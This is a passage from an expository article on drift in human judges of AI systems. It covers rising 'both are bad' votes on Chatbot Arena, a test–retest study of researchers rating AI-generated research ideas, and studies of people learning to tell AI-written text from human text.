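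The fixed effects matter a great deal here because judge drift and model improvement almost cancelled each other out in the raw vote shares. Across all votes on the site, "both are bad" made up 19.4% in May 2023 and 20.6% in August 2024. Over that period, the models improved so much that a typical one from August 2024 would be expected to score about 78% against a typical one from May 2023, counting a tie as half a win. If the voters had not changed, "both are bad" votes should have become much rarer.

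### More rejections of the same answers

For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, with a standard error of 0.18. The share averaged 17.1% over the period. In 2024 alone, when voters cast 92% of these votes, it rose by 1.91 points a month. The standard error of 0.18 allows for influences that affect all votes in a given week. Without that allowance it would have been 0.07, much as the usual formula understated the uncertainty of Google's speech tests.

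Few pairs stayed on the site for long. Half of the votes are on pairs that voters judged over about two months or less, so the overall trend combines many short, overlapping periods. As a more direct check, Chen and colleagues compared votes on the fourteen pairs that had at least 50 votes in both May–October 2023 and February–August 2024. The share of rejections rose in all fourteen, from an average of 15.5% to 23.3%. The later votes came 5.3 months after the earlier ones on average, so the increase was about 1.5 points a month.

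If the perceived quality of the better answer follows a bell curve, these two percentages imply that the threshold rose by about 0.29 standard deviations, from z(0.155) = −1.02 to z(0.233) = −0.73. The votes would have been the same if the threshold had stayed fixed and perceived quality had fallen by the same amount.

The pace is less certain than the direction. Among pairs that stayed on the site for at least six months, mostly older models with public weights, the rise was 1.10 points a month, equivalent to about 13 points a year. The main estimate is 21 points a year.

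### Which of the two is better

The additional rejections replaced votes for one of the two answers. The share of those votes fell by 1.62 points a month, while the share of ties hardly changed. This is slightly puzzling, because a higher threshold should also turn a tie between two poor answers into a rejection. Perhaps most ties were between two good answers. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) contains evidence that suggests this. Tang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rate the questions behind 3,000 Arena votes and found that draws were over a third more likely on the easiest questions, which almost any model can answer. The difference in overall strength between the two models had almost no effect. However, they treated all draws as one outcome, so their result doesn't distinguish ties between good answers from ties between poor ones.

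When voters chose an answer, they picked the stronger model's 66.7% of the time. Chen and colleagues defined the stronger model by its Bradley–Terry rating over the whole period, and left out pairs with almost equal ratings. In 2024 the stronger model's share showed no trend. The 95% confidence interval for its total change from January to August runs from −1.9 to +1.9 points. But voters became harder to please over the same months, with the share of "both are bad" votes rising by about 14 points.

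The stronger model's share was less stable in 2023. It fell during the first months, at one point to 9.4 points below its May 2023 level, and from December onwards it stayed 4 to 6 points below that level. The early votes were few and covered a small set of models, so this may be partly noise. But a fall from 72% to 67%, for example, would mean that the stronger model's lead had shrunk by a quarter relative to the noise in voters' judgments. Voters may have become worse at telling the answers apart, or may have moved to questions on which the models differed less. The evidence for stable preferences therefore comes only from 2024.

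The votes for one answer are also a selected group, because a stricter voter removes the pairs in which both answers looked poor. In the made-up example used to introduce the threshold rule, the two models' answers averaged 1.5 and 1.0, with a noise of 1. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 1.0 increases the stronger model's share of the remaining votes from 64.2% to 65.0%, although nothing about the comparison itself has changed. This increase could offset a slight loss of sensitivity and leave the line flat, but it is too small to offset a large loss.

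### Harder questions, altered servers, new buttons

The questions people ask a frozen model on Arena have changed over time. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that the share of questions in Russian rose from 1% in April 2023 to 8.8% a year later, and that mathematics, coding and longer conversations became more common. If questions became harder, voters would reject more answers even if their standards stayed the same.

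Two other changes could have the same effect. A company can run the same model with different hidden instructions or a different limit on answer length, and the site can alter its voting page. Chen and colleagues repeated their analysis on subsets of the votes and with various factors held constant:

| Votes included, or factors held constant | Rise in "both are bad", points a month | Standard error |
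|---|---|---|
| All votes on frozen pairs | 1.71 | 0.18 |
| Language, subject and difficulty of the question held constant | 1.63 | 0.15 |
| Only easy, single questions in English | 1.30 | 0.17 |
| Only dated or numbered OpenAI and Anthropic versions | 1.41 | 0.20 |
| Only models with public weights | 2.12 | 0.29 |
| Only models whose answers kept a steady length | 1.16 | 0.16 |
| Within periods between major changes to the voting page | 2.61 | 0.48 |
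| Within periods between any changes to the voting page | 1.03 | 0.31 |
| Last week of the log left out | 1.56 | 0.17 |

Every version shows a clear rise, but some rule out alternative explanations better than others. The log does not include the text of questions or answers, so the analysis relies on labels that a language model assigned to each question, such as whether it called for problem-solving or specialist knowledge. Two questions with the same labels can differ greatly in difficulty.

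Chen and colleagues tried to estimate how much such hidden differences could matter. By one standard calculation, to explain away the trend they would have to be 36 times as strongly related to it as the labelled differences are. That figure assumes that a complete description of the questions would predict votes only slightly better than the labels do, and the labels account for about 2% of the variation in votes on a given pair. If a complete description accounted for 10%, the factor would drop to 2.7, which is still a fairly demanding condition but no longer an absurd one. A comparison of identical questions would settle the matter. The closest available substitute in the log, a set of frequently repeated questions, gives a similar rise of 1.61 points, but its standard error of 0.96 makes it too imprecise to help.

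Only eight of the 40 models with enough data passed the check on answer length, which is a reason for some caution about calling the models "frozen". For example, answers from llama-3-70b-instruct grew by 5.9% a month, and answers from gpt-4-0125-preview shrank by 4.0% a month. Either new kinds of question or a change in how companies ran the models could explain this. The eight models that passed show a smaller rise than the full set, but they also cover different pairs and months.

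Changes to the voting page look like a weaker explanation. After the eleven largest changes, the share of rejections jumped up or down by 1.6 points on average, no more than around dates when nothing had happened. The only two statistically significant jumps were downward.

### The same voters and new ones

The log has a scrambled identifier for each voter, so it can be checked for change within individuals, which turnover alone would not produce. Among the 24,508 identifiers that appear over at least a month, rejections of the same pairs rose by 1.90 points a month. For the few that judged the same pair again more than a month later, the rise was 2.30 points, with a standard error of 0.68.

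Later newcomers were harsher too. Chen and colleagues looked only at each identifier's first recorded vote and found that rejections of the same pair rose by 1.25 points with each month of later arrival. If these really were first visits, the voters can't have been reacting to earlier answers on the site. But we can't tell from their votes whether better chatbots elsewhere had raised their expectations or they were more critical to begin with.

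Chen and colleagues also tested for a short-lived contrast, in which an excellent answer makes the next pair look poor. The site chooses which models a visitor sees, which creates a natural experiment. Voters who had just seen a stronger model were no more likely to reject the next pair. In the speech tests, by contrast, the other voices in a session probably caused most of the fall in scores. Listeners there rated dozens of samples in one sitting, while an Arena identifier has fewer than four votes on average. If Arena voters are comparing answers with better ones, they must be drawing mostly on what they have seen over a longer time.

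Both results depend on how well voter identifiers match people, and they match only loosely because Arena derives them from network addresses. A family or an office may share one address, so an apparent change within one voter could be one colleague taking over from another. Someone who returns from a new address looks like a newcomer, so regular visitors who had become stricter could make newcomers seem stricter too. Together, the two results still make it unlikely that turnover explains all of the drift, but they can't show how much comes from voters changing their minds and how much from changes in who votes.

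### Subtracting the shared drift

An evaluator who wants to know whether one model has changed does not need to know why voters became harsher, provided that they became harsher towards all models alike. Chen and colleagues tested this on 18 frozen models with at least 10,000 votes each. For each model, they

1. set aside every pair that included it;
2. used all other frozen pairs to estimate how far the share of rejections in each month differed from that in the first month, again with a fixed effect for each pair;
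3. subtracted that month's difference from the verdicts on the model's own pairs;
4. measured the trend that remained.

Suppose voters reject both answers in 15% of a model's comparisons in January and 23% in June, and that the rejection rate for all other frozen pairs rises by 7 points over the same months. Subtracting those 7 points gives a corrected June figure of 16%, so only one point of the rise can be attributed to the model.

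Before the correction, rejections rose significantly for 17 of the 18 models, and the average rise across all 18 was 1.40 points a month. After it, the average was 0.19 points a month, with three models still showing a significant rise and one a significant fall. Each model's correction came entirely from other models' pairs, which would not have predicted its trend if each model had declined for reasons of its own.

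This matters for complaints that a chatbot "got dumber". A company that tracked rejections of its own unchanged model would very probably have concluded that the model was declining. But such complaints can also be correct. Chen and colleagues cite earlier research that found the model behind ChatGPT behaved differently in June 2023 than in March. The correction helps tell the cases apart. If rejections of a product rise much faster than rejections of frozen models in the same months, the product, or the questions people ask it, has probably changed.

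However, the correction's success does not prove that the voters were the cause. Harder questions or a confusing new voting page would also affect all models, and the same subtraction would remove those effects.

It also assumes that the drift adds the same number of percentage points for every model, whereas a shift in the threshold would add different amounts. The shift of 0.29 standard deviations that raised rejections from 15.5% to 23.3% would raise them from 5% to only about 9% for a much better pair, and from 40% to 51% for a much worse one. Subtracting 7.8 points from 9% would leave about 1%, so the better pair would seem to have improved from its original 5% when it had not changed. The problem was small in the Arena data, since the strongest and weakest thirds of the pairs drifted at nearly the same rate. For a new model that voters rarely reject, subtracting on the z scale would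 be safer.

### Higher standards or closer reading

Even if the whole drift comes from the voters, the votes do not show whether people raised their threshold or started to notice flaws they used to miss, such as invented references and faulty code. Voters did not get better at picking the stronger model in 2024, but this is weak evidence that they were not noticing more flaws, because a reader who finds more flaws in both answers does not necessarily see the difference between them more clearly.

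The cause is uncertain for a similar reason. Chen and colleagues favour the idea that people's standards follow the best AI they have used. Rejections of fixed pairs rose with the average strength of the models on the site, but that average rose almost linearly over time (its correlation with the date was 0.99). Anything else that grew steadily over the same months would fit equally well, such as media coverage of AI errors or people's experience of relying on AI at work. The arrival of individual models gives little further evidence for the idea. Rejections jumped by 5 points when GPT-4o appeared in May 2024, but fell by about 1 point after the April version of GPT-4 Turbo, which was also the best model on the site when it arrived.

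### Can rankings be compared across years?

Although preferences were stable in 2024, leaderboard scores, which depend on which model wins, are only partly safe from drift. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* explains that the site keeps one frozen model, mixtral-8x7b-instruct-v0.1, at a score of 1,114 and measures all others against it, which it says makes scores comparable across periods. This fixes the zero point of the scale, but the size of its units can still change.

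The way undecided votes are counted can change those units. In their own ratings, Chen and colleagues count both a tie and a "both are bad" vote as half a win for each side. Suppose the stronger of two models always wins two-thirds of the decisive votes, while the share of votes that are decisive falls from 70% to 56%, roughly as it did in 2024. Its overall score then drops from 61.7% to 59.3%, and its lead shrinks from 83 to 66 rating points. The weaker model seems to catch up only because voters have become stricter, even though neither the models nor anyone's preference between them has changed. Leaving undecided votes out of the ratings would prevent this, and Tang and colleagues found that doing so also predicted later votes 1 to 3% better in relative terms.

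Singh and colleagues raise a different problem, which is that old votes reflect the tasks users set at the time. They tested its effect in a simulation with four models and two kinds of task. One model beat another 90% of the time on the first task but only 20% of the time on the second. When the mix of tasks shifted towards the second and all the models stayed in the competition, the rating system ranked them sensibly. When one model left before the shift, its outdated results distorted the positions of the others. The same could happen on Arena, where 205 of the 243 models they examined had almost stopped appearing by April 2025, although the site officially listed only 47 as retired.

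Several members of that team worked at Cohere, whose models compete on Arena, but the point about retired models does not depend on their view of the site's fairness. Retiring models also matters for the correction by frozen models, because estimating the drift requires fresh votes on old models.

Small movements at the top of the leaderboard deserve little weight in any case. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, searched for the votes with the most influence on first place. Removing two of 57,477 votes swapped the top two models, both versions of GPT-4. In both votes, one of these models had lost to an opponent ranked below 40th. Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of one model at the same time, and the copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models between them. A 17-point change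 in a frozen model's score from one year to the next would therefore not be evidence of anything by itself.

These criticisms weaken the finding about "both are bad" votes less. That finding is based on a trend across more than a million votes, and excluding the most active 1% of voters, who cast 22% of the votes, barely changes the trend.

### The site since August 2024

The log that Chen and colleagues used ends on 14 August 2024. In its final week, traffic surged and rejections jumped by almost 9 points. It is unclear whether voters have kept getting harsher since then, and changes to the site, now called Arena, have made this more difficult to determine.

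Since 27 May 2025, visitors have been able to vote several times in one conversation. After each vote, the site reveals the models' names, draws a new pair and shows both new models the answer that won the last round. If the visitor rejected both answers, the site shows each new model one of the rejected answers. About 30% of votes in LMArena's analysis of that spring and summer came from later rounds, so an evaluator continuing the old series would have to use only first-round votes.

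Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* lists further changes. In July 2025 the site tightened its existing filter for repeated questions, which removes about 10% of all votes, and in September it started to filter out people with statistically unusual voting patterns. The largest change came in May 2026, when the leaderboard began to count votes from ordinary chats that the site had turned into comparisons. These chats contain longer and harder questions. Visitors in them can choose an answer or skip the vote, and Arena does not use the skips, so these votes don't show when a person finds both answers bad. A fall in the overall share of "both are bad" votes after May 2026 could come from this change alone.

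LMArena has released about 140,000 later conversations, from April to July 2025, with full text and a label for "both are bad". At the earlier pace, rejections would have risen by only five or six points over those fourteen weeks, and the new voting page arrived midway through. Researchers can check the difficulty of questions better with the text than with labels, but they can't compare identical questions, because different pairs of models almost never received the same one, as Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena 140K* notes.

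An older release, LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Conversation Dataset Release* (2023), may be more useful. It made public 33,000 conversations from the site's first three months, together with the votes. An evaluator could show the same questions and answers to people today, as speech researchers did with old recordings. Harder questions or altered models could not then explain a difference in the verdicts. The evaluator would have to leave out questions about current events, because voters would rightly reject answers that were correct in 2023 but are now wrong.

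## Scientists who rated the same research idea twice

Arena's voter identifiers show only roughly whether a returning voter is the same person. Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) avoided this problem in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* by sending two surveys to the same 63 researchers at Duke University, typically about three weeks apart. One research idea appeared in both surveys, and Zhang and colleagues used the change in each researcher's rating of it to correct that researcher's ratings of ideas from an AI system.

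### The two surveys

For each participant, GPT-4o wrote 100 research ideas in a suitable field. A second language model scored them on eight qualities, such as originality, clarity and ease of implementation. The system combined these scores using weights that Zhang and colleagues set by hand, and chose six ideas for the first survey. Participants scored the six ideas on the same eight qualities and gave each an overall rating from 0 to 10.

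The seventh idea in each survey was the control and served as the anchor. It came from a paper that other people had published close to the participant's field. A language model summarised it in the same format as the AI ideas, and participants did not know that they would see it again.

Between the surveys, Zhang and colleagues used the faculty members' ratings from the first survey to tune how the system selected ideas. They adjusted the model's scores to resemble people's, and re-estimated how much each quality should count towards the overall rating. The tuned system then chose six ideas for the second survey from the same 100, so any real gain had to come from better selection. On average, 2.78 of the six had already been in the first survey.

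### The gain before and after correction

For each participant, the correction is a subtraction:

corrected gain = (AI₂ − AI₁) − (control₂ − control₁)

AI₁ and AI₂ are the person's average ratings of the six AI ideas in the first and second surveys. If someone's average for the AI ideas rises from 5 to 6 and their rating of the control rises from 6 to 7, the corrected gain is zero. The subtraction assumes that a person who became more generous towards the control became more generous towards the AI ideas by the same amount.

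| | Average change, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Control idea | +0.44 | −0.12 to 1.01 |
| AI ideas before correction | +0.29 | not reported |
| AI ideas after correction | −0.16 | −0.77 to 0.45 |

These figures come from the later version of the paper, which keeps all 63 participants. The abstract of the first version reported a rise of 0.61 points on the control (P = 0.005), which put the corrected gain at −0.33 (−0.86 to 0.19). That version probably left out six people whose two ratings were especially far apart. In the later version, the rise has a P value of 0.121, so chance could easily have produced it. Zhang and colleagues tried several rules for excluding inconsistent participants, and the rise was statistically significant under only one.

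The paper concludes that the gains from tuning were transient, but the corrected interval contains both zero and the original gain of 0.29. When the AI ideas that appeared in both surveys were left out, the gain was 0.57 points before correction and 0.12 after. Sixty-three people with one control each were too few to determine whether the tuned system chose better ideas.

Zhang and colleagues point out that the tuned model's scores agreed less well with people's ratings in the second survey. Changing human standards could explain this, but so could two statistical effects. The researchers had fitted the model to faculty members' ratings from the first survey, which meant fitting it partly to chance quirks in those ratings. The second survey also contained only ideas that the tuned model had scored highly, and differences within a narrow range are harder to predict.

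### How consistent each researcher was

*Test–retest reliability* is how consistently the same judge rates the same item on two occasions. For the overall rating of the control, it was 0.59 (95% interval 0.35 to 0.76), where 1 is perfect consistency. Roughly 59% of the variation in these ratings came from lasting differences between people and between their control ideas, and the rest came from changes between the two surveys.

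Individual changes had a standard deviation of about 2.24 points. If nobody's opinion had really changed, 95% of these differences would still fall within

1.96 × 2.24 ≈ 4.4 points

of zero. A researcher who gave the idea a 4 in the first survey and an 8 in the second would therefore not have changed by enough to rule out ordinary inconsistency. Ratings of single qualities were often less reliable still. Agreement between the two ratings of clarity was only 0.28, where 0 is the level expected by chance, although not a word of the text had changed.

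Other tasks produce steadier judgments. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated how similar two AI answers were. When they rated the same pair again, their scores changed by an average of 0.21 to 0.33 points on a five-point scale, or at most 8% of its range. If the changes in the Duke study followed a bell curve, their average size was about 1.8 points, or 18% of the range. The promise of an early research idea is presumably harder to judge than the similarity of two texts.

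People can also be inconsistent when they compare two answers. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared pairs of AI answers, then compared the same pairs again three days later. They preferred the same answer both times in 68% of 75 comparisons. The rate was 74% when they had first called one answer much better and 59% when they had called it slightly better.

Few researchers check whether the same judge gives the same rating twice. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) cites a survey of more than 80,000 papers in the ACL Anthology, the main archive of language-processing research. Only 56 of them reported test–retest reliability.

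### The cost of a single control

Inconsistent ratings affect a group average less than one person's result, because some ratings go up while others go down. But the corrected gain is the difference between two averages, and in the Duke study the average for the control was far noisier than the average for the AI ideas. Each person's control result came from one idea per survey, while their AI result came from six.

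The change in a person's rating of a single idea has a variance of about 2.24², or 5.02. If inconsistency is unrelated from one idea to the next, the average over six ideas has a sixth of that variance. With N people and k control ideas each, the variance of the corrected gain is then

Var = (5.02 / N) · (1/6 + 1/k)

For 63 people and one control idea, this gives a variance of 0.093. The standard error is therefore 0.305, and the 95% margin is ±0.61, which matches the published interval. The single control idea accounts for six-sevenths of the variance.

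| Control ideas per person | Standard error | 95% margin | Chance that a real gain of 0.3 looks like a loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | ±0.61 | 16% |
| 2 | 0.23 | ±0.46 | 10% |
| 3 | 0.20 | ±0.40 | 7% |
| 6 | 0.16 | ±0.33 | 3% |

By the same reasoning, the uncorrected gain of 0.29 would have a margin of only about ±0.23, so it would have been statistically significant. With correction, the margin is ±0.61, so a gain of 0.29 would not have been significant even if the control's average rating had not changed. A single noisy anchor can just as easily create a gain. If chance had moved the control down by 0.44 points instead of up, the corrected gain would have been 0.73, with an interval entirely above zero.

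A supplementary analysis supports using more anchors. When 24 people rated all seven ideas twice, their ratings rose by 0.13 points on average, with an interval from −0.24 to 0.51. That margin of about ±0.38 is close to the ±0.36 that the formula gives under its assumptions for 24 people and seven ideas, and narrower than the ±0.57 from 63 people who rated one control.

Recruiting more people would also help, but it is an expensive substitute for adding controls. An evaluator with one control per person would need about 220 researchers to match the precision of 63 with six controls each. Adding five controls per person would lengthen each survey from seven ideas to twelve. The correction was easier for Arena's votes because many shared reference pairs were available.

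Using several controls helps even if some errors aren't independent. The subtraction removes a generous mood that raises all of a researcher's ratings, as Thurstone's comparisons do, although averaging over several controls would not. If such shifts are common, the AI ideas account for more of the remaining noise than the formula assumes, so extra controls help somewhat less than the table suggests.

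### Random inconsistency and systematic drift

Despite its title, the paper shows that scientists are inconsistent but leaves open whether their standards drift. Random inconsistency moves some ratings up and others down, whereas systematic drift moves them mostly in one direction. The large individual changes are clear evidence of random inconsistency, but the average rise of 0.44 points is weak evidence of drift because its interval includes zero.

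The details did not point to a gradual change either. People with a longer gap between surveys did not change significantly more than others. Ratings did not shift significantly on any of the eight qualities, and neither did the weight people gave each one. The study was small, so it could have missed modest effects. Even if the rise was real, participants may simply have become more comfortable with the survey. The estimated change was towards more generous ratings, while Arena's voters became harsher.

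When judges sort items into categories twice, an evaluator can compare how many labels changed in each direction. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) studies the "X rather than Y" phrasing in research papers. Two annotators marked which examples annoyed them, and each labelled 80 examples twice without knowing it. The first annotator gave 61 of them the same label both times. Three labels changed to "annoying" and four changed from "annoying" to another label, as one would expect from random inconsistency.

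The second annotator kept 67 labels, and changed two to "annoying" and none from it. Two changes are too few to tell drift from chance. Yet this annotator's share of "annoying" labels for papers from 2026 rose from 5.6% in one batch to 10.0% in the next, labelled on a different day. The repeats were hidden well enough, but very few of them involved such a rare label. An evaluator who wants to measure drift in a rare verdict needs many anchors that are close to receiving it.

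Systematic changes can also cancel out in a total. In *How Annotation Trains Annotators*, Markiewicz, Bajcar and colleagues (2026) had 25 people look for persuasion techniques, such as flattery, in AI-written dialogues. Each person labelled 30 dialogues, then about 175 others over two weeks, and finally the first 30 again. On average they kept only about 65% of their labels for a technique, but the total number of labels fell only from 1,821 to 1,816.

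Although the total was stable, the ten psychologists and communication experts listed more possible consequences of giving in to the persuasion, which was also part of the task. Their average rose from 2.28 consequences per dialogue to 3.27, while the average for the other fifteen annotators, who were teachers, parents and adolescents, rose only from 2.45 to 2.51. The choice of techniques also shifted, with "labeling" rising by 46% and "liking" falling by 25%. These were the largest changes among 20 techniques, so chance may have inflated them.

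Markiewicz and colleagues interpret the changes mainly as learning, and language models that learned from the later labels performed slightly better. A question-and-answer session after the first 30 dialogues may have contributed to the changes. For an evaluator, such learning is still judge drift, as was the intelligence analysts' improvement after half an hour of training.

Collecting more ratings reduces inconsistency but does not remove drift that all judges share. *Reliability of AI Agents* (Zhang and Esposito, 2026) describes each score of a deployed AI agent as the sum of the agent's current reliability, the reviewer's strictness and random noise. Averaging more scores shrinks only the noise. If every reviewer becomes more lenient by the same amount, the average rises by that amount no matter how many sessions they review.

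Zhang and Esposito's own data came from an AI agent that conducts job interviews. Two reviewers who scored the same batches differed by 0.79 standard deviations, and when the stricter one joined, the agent's apparent improvement stalled. After adjusting for this difference, they found that the agent's reliability rose by 0.53 standard deviations between March and August 2026. The adjustment assumes that each reviewer's strictness stayed constant. Only one reviewer had scored every batch, and if she had gradually become more lenient, the agent would have appeared to improve even if it hadn't. Support tickets gave some independent evidence of real improvement, since complaints about interviews fell by about 10% a month relative to tickets about technical issues. Having her rescore some of the March recordings in August would have tested her consistency directly.

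## Readers who try to tell AI text from human text

When readers guess whether a person or an AI wrote a text, an evaluator can check their guesses against the true author. The scores from the researchers at Duke could not be checked this way, because a research idea has no true score out of 10. With authorship guesses, an evaluator can count hits and false alarms and test whether readers' sensitivity grows with experience. If it does, text from an unchanged model will seem less human to readers every year.

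### Brief training on GPT-3 text

In *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, Clark, August and colleagues (2021) tested crowd workers on stories, news articles and recipes. Each person read five texts, some by people and some by GPT-2 or its successor GPT-3, and rated them from "definitely human-written" to "definitely machine-generated". New groups then did the GPT-3 task after one of three kinds of short training: written advice, three practice texts with answers and explanations, or three practice pairs, each with one human and one machine text.

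The paper gives the hit rate H and the share of "machine" verdicts. Since half of the texts were human, the false-alarm rate follows:

F = 2 × (share of "machine" verdicts) − H

| Texts and training | AI texts called AI | Human texts called AI | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, no training | 48% | 32% | 0.41 | 0.27 |
| GPT-3, no training | 36% | 35% | 0.02 | 0.37 |
| GPT-3, written advice | 39% | 35% | 0.11 | 0.33 |
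| GPT-3, practice texts | 50% | 39% | 0.27 | 0.14 |
| GPT-3, practice pairs | 50% | 45% | 0.13 | 0.06 |

The fall from 0.41 to 0.02 is good evidence of a model change, because Clark and colleagues recruited both groups of readers in the same way and gave them the same task. Untrained readers could not tell GPT-3's text from human text.

Training changed readers' verdicts more than it improved their ability to tell AI text from human text. Only the practice texts raised accuracy significantly, from 50% to 55%. After the practice pairs, GPT-3's pass rate was 50% instead of 64%, but readers also mistook far more human texts for machine-made ones. If they had kept their old criterion, their small gain in sensitivity would have lowered the pass rate only to about 62%.

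The readers' comments suggest that the criterion moved because many untrained readers had underestimated what a machine could write. One took a pirate's wish to be at home with his wife and son as a sign of a human author, although GPT-3 had written the story. Seeing a few examples made readers suspect a wider range of texts, but gave them few reliable clues for telling which ones a machine had written.

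### Feedback after every answer

In *Learning to detect AI texts and learning the limits*, Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025) gave readers many more chances to learn than three practice texts allow. They took texts of many genres from a Czech corpus and had GPT-4o continue the first 500 words of each. They showed 254 native speakers the machine's continuation beside the human author's, each about 100 words long, and asked which one a person had written. Each participant judged 17 random pairs. One randomly chosen group learned the correct answer after every pair, while the control group learned its results only at the end.

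| | Correct choices | 95% interval | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 55.4% | 52.0–58.7% | 0.19 |
| Feedback after every pair | 65.1% | 62.4–67.8% | 0.55 |

The same GPT-4o passages passed as human in 45% of pairs among readers who got no feedback and 35% among readers who did. A general suspicion of AI can't explain the difference, because this was a forced choice. The 35% includes the readers' first attempts, so it understates how well they could do by the end. Their odds of a correct answer rose by about 5% with each pair, enough to more than double over the session, while the odds in the group without feedback did not rise.

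Some people in the group without feedback were wrong much more often than chance would produce. Laubrock (2026) explains in *Represented but misread*, a study mainly of AI models as judges, that a bias towards one answer can't push sensitivity (d′) below zero, because it moves the criterion for all texts alike. A judge with a negative d′ must therefore be picking up a real difference between AI and human text and reading it the wrong way round.

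Averages can hide readers who notice a difference between AI and human text but mistake which is which. If half of a group choose correctly in 70% of pairs and the other half in 30%, the group scores 50% and appears to see no difference, yet each member has a d′ of 0.74 in one direction or the other. This may partly explain why feedback works so quickly, since someone who already notices the difference only has to learn which side is the AI.

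### Confidence and false beliefs

Participants also rated their confidence from 1 to 7, averaging 4.2 with feedback and 4.3 without. Without feedback, each additional point of confidence was associated with 13% lower odds of being right, and people who chose 7 were right less than half of the time. With feedback, confident people were usually right, although the rise in accuracy across the whole scale was not statistically significant (p = 0.086). Giving extra weight to confident verdicts would therefore make the results of untrained readers less accurate.

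The most damaging belief was that the more readable passage was human. Participants tended to assume this, although they found the AI passage easier to read in about 70% of pairs. Without feedback, their odds of a correct answer were 7.9 times as high when the human passage seemed more readable. With feedback the ratio was 3.4, so people had unlearned only part of the belief.

Readers also expected AI to write static, formal, tightly connected prose that ranged over several themes. In the group without feedback, accuracy depended significantly on whether the machine's passage matched each of these four expectations. None of the four effects was significant in the feedback group, which Milička and colleagues take to mean that feedback corrected a stereotype. That is convincing for static prose, where the estimated effect was 0.30 without feedback and 0.08 with it. The effect for formality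 was only slightly smaller with feedback (0.28, compared with 0.33), so readers may have kept relying on that clue.

In the preprint *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025), practice on seventeen pairs of texts with answers helped readers tell AI text from human text. The researchers had also predicted that people who used language models more often would do better, but they found no such effect in either group. This may be because people who use chatbots every day rarely have to guess who wrote a text and then find out whether they were right.

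### People who edit AI text for a living

A much-cited study appears to contradict this. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) hired freelancers to judge whether English non-fiction articles of up to 1,000 words were written by AI, and to explain each verdict in a paragraph. Four people who didn't use language models, or didn't use them for writing, labeled 57% of GPT-4o's articles as AI-written, but also 52% of the human ones, for a d′ of about 0.1. Five people who often used language models for writing and editing labeled 93% of the AI articles as AI-written and only 3% of the human ones, for a d′ of about 3.3.

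These five then read four more sets of 60 articles, half by people and half by AI. They never learned which answers were wrong. In the third set, GPT-4o had paraphrased its own articles sentence by sentence. For the last set, Russell and colleagues paid the experts to list the clues they looked for, then told o1-Pro, a newer OpenAI model, to avoid those clues. Russell and colleagues call such text "humanized".

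| AI articles | AI articles called AI | Human articles called AI | d′ | Errors by majority vote, out of 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 93% | 3% | 3.3 | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94% | 10% | 2.8 | 0 |
| GPT-4o, paraphrased | 95% | 4% | 3.4 | 0 |
| o1-Pro | 79% | 3% | 2.7 | 1 |
| o1-Pro, humanized | 74% | 7% | 2.1 | 0 |

The percentages are averages over the five experts. By majority vote, the experts misjudged one of the 300 articles, an AI text they labeled as human. Individually, they made between 12 and 64 mistakes.

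One reader accounts for most of the decline in the last two rows. This reader recognised 93% of the paraphrased articles but only 17% of o1-Pro's and none of the humanized ones, because those contained the contractions and slang that the reader took as signs of a human author. The other four had a d′ of 3.4 for o1-Pro and 2.8 for the humanized articles. Another expert, who had never used Claude and relied heavily on typical AI vocabulary, missed 20% of Claude's articles and mistook 30% of the human articles in that set for AI.

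Experience with one model therefore doesn't carry over evenly to the next, but using anchors to correct for judge drift assumes that it does. The reader who had trouble with Claude's texts would have looked reliable on stored GPT-4o texts.

The study is weaker evidence that using AI makes people good at spotting it. Russell and colleagues wanted to find the upper limit of human performance, and chose the experts by testing them. Only one of the first five freelancers did well. The researchers then recruited ten more who all used language models frequently and worked with text professionally. Six of these ten did not qualify. Five failed a trial of five difficult articles, and the sixth scored below 90% on the full first set. Selecting experts this way also inflates their result on the first set, which they had to do well on to stay in the study, but not their results on the other four sets.

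The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Some people who work closely with AI text are excellent at recognising it, either because of that work or because they were already excellent readers, while the average frequent user may gain little. Russell's readers also had several times as much text to judge from. Zhao and colleagues found that chatbot use helped people recognise GPT-5's answers but not GPT-4's, which fits neither account neatly.

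In *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?*, Wang, Xing and colleagues (2025) looked for the same upper limit in nine languages. Their 19 readers were native speakers who studied or worked in language technology, and most of the tests used pairs of texts. Accuracy averaged 87.6% and ranged from 50.1% for Arabic tweets to 100% for Russian news, though many of the individual figures come from a single reader.

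The tweets came in four Arabic dialects and appeared one at a time. An accuracy of 50.1% suggests plain guessing, but the two rates behind it are more informative:

| Dialect | AI tweets called AI | Human tweets called AI | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egyptian | 56% | 48% | 0.20 | −0.05 |
| Moroccan | 51% | 46% | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| Levantine | 36% | 31% | 0.15 | 0.43 |
| Gulf | 29% | 19% | 0.33 | 0.73 |

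The same person judged all four sets. AI tweets passed as human 44% of the time in Egyptian Arabic and 71% of the time in Gulf Arabic, although the Gulf tweets were, if anything, slightly easier to tell from human ones. The pass rate was higher because the reader was much less inclined to label Gulf tweets as AI. Pass rates alone would have made the models look better at writing Gulf Arabic than Egyptian Arabic.

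Skill at recognising AI style may also affect which texts people prefer. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) compared readers who had graduate training in writing with other college-educated readers. When the AI was given only instructions and examples, the trained writers were much less likely to choose passages that an automatic detector rated as AI-like. The other readers did not penalise such passages. If a pool of judges gradually becomes more like the trained writers, an unchanged model could win fewer preference votes as well as pass for human less often.

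### Half an hour of instruction on images

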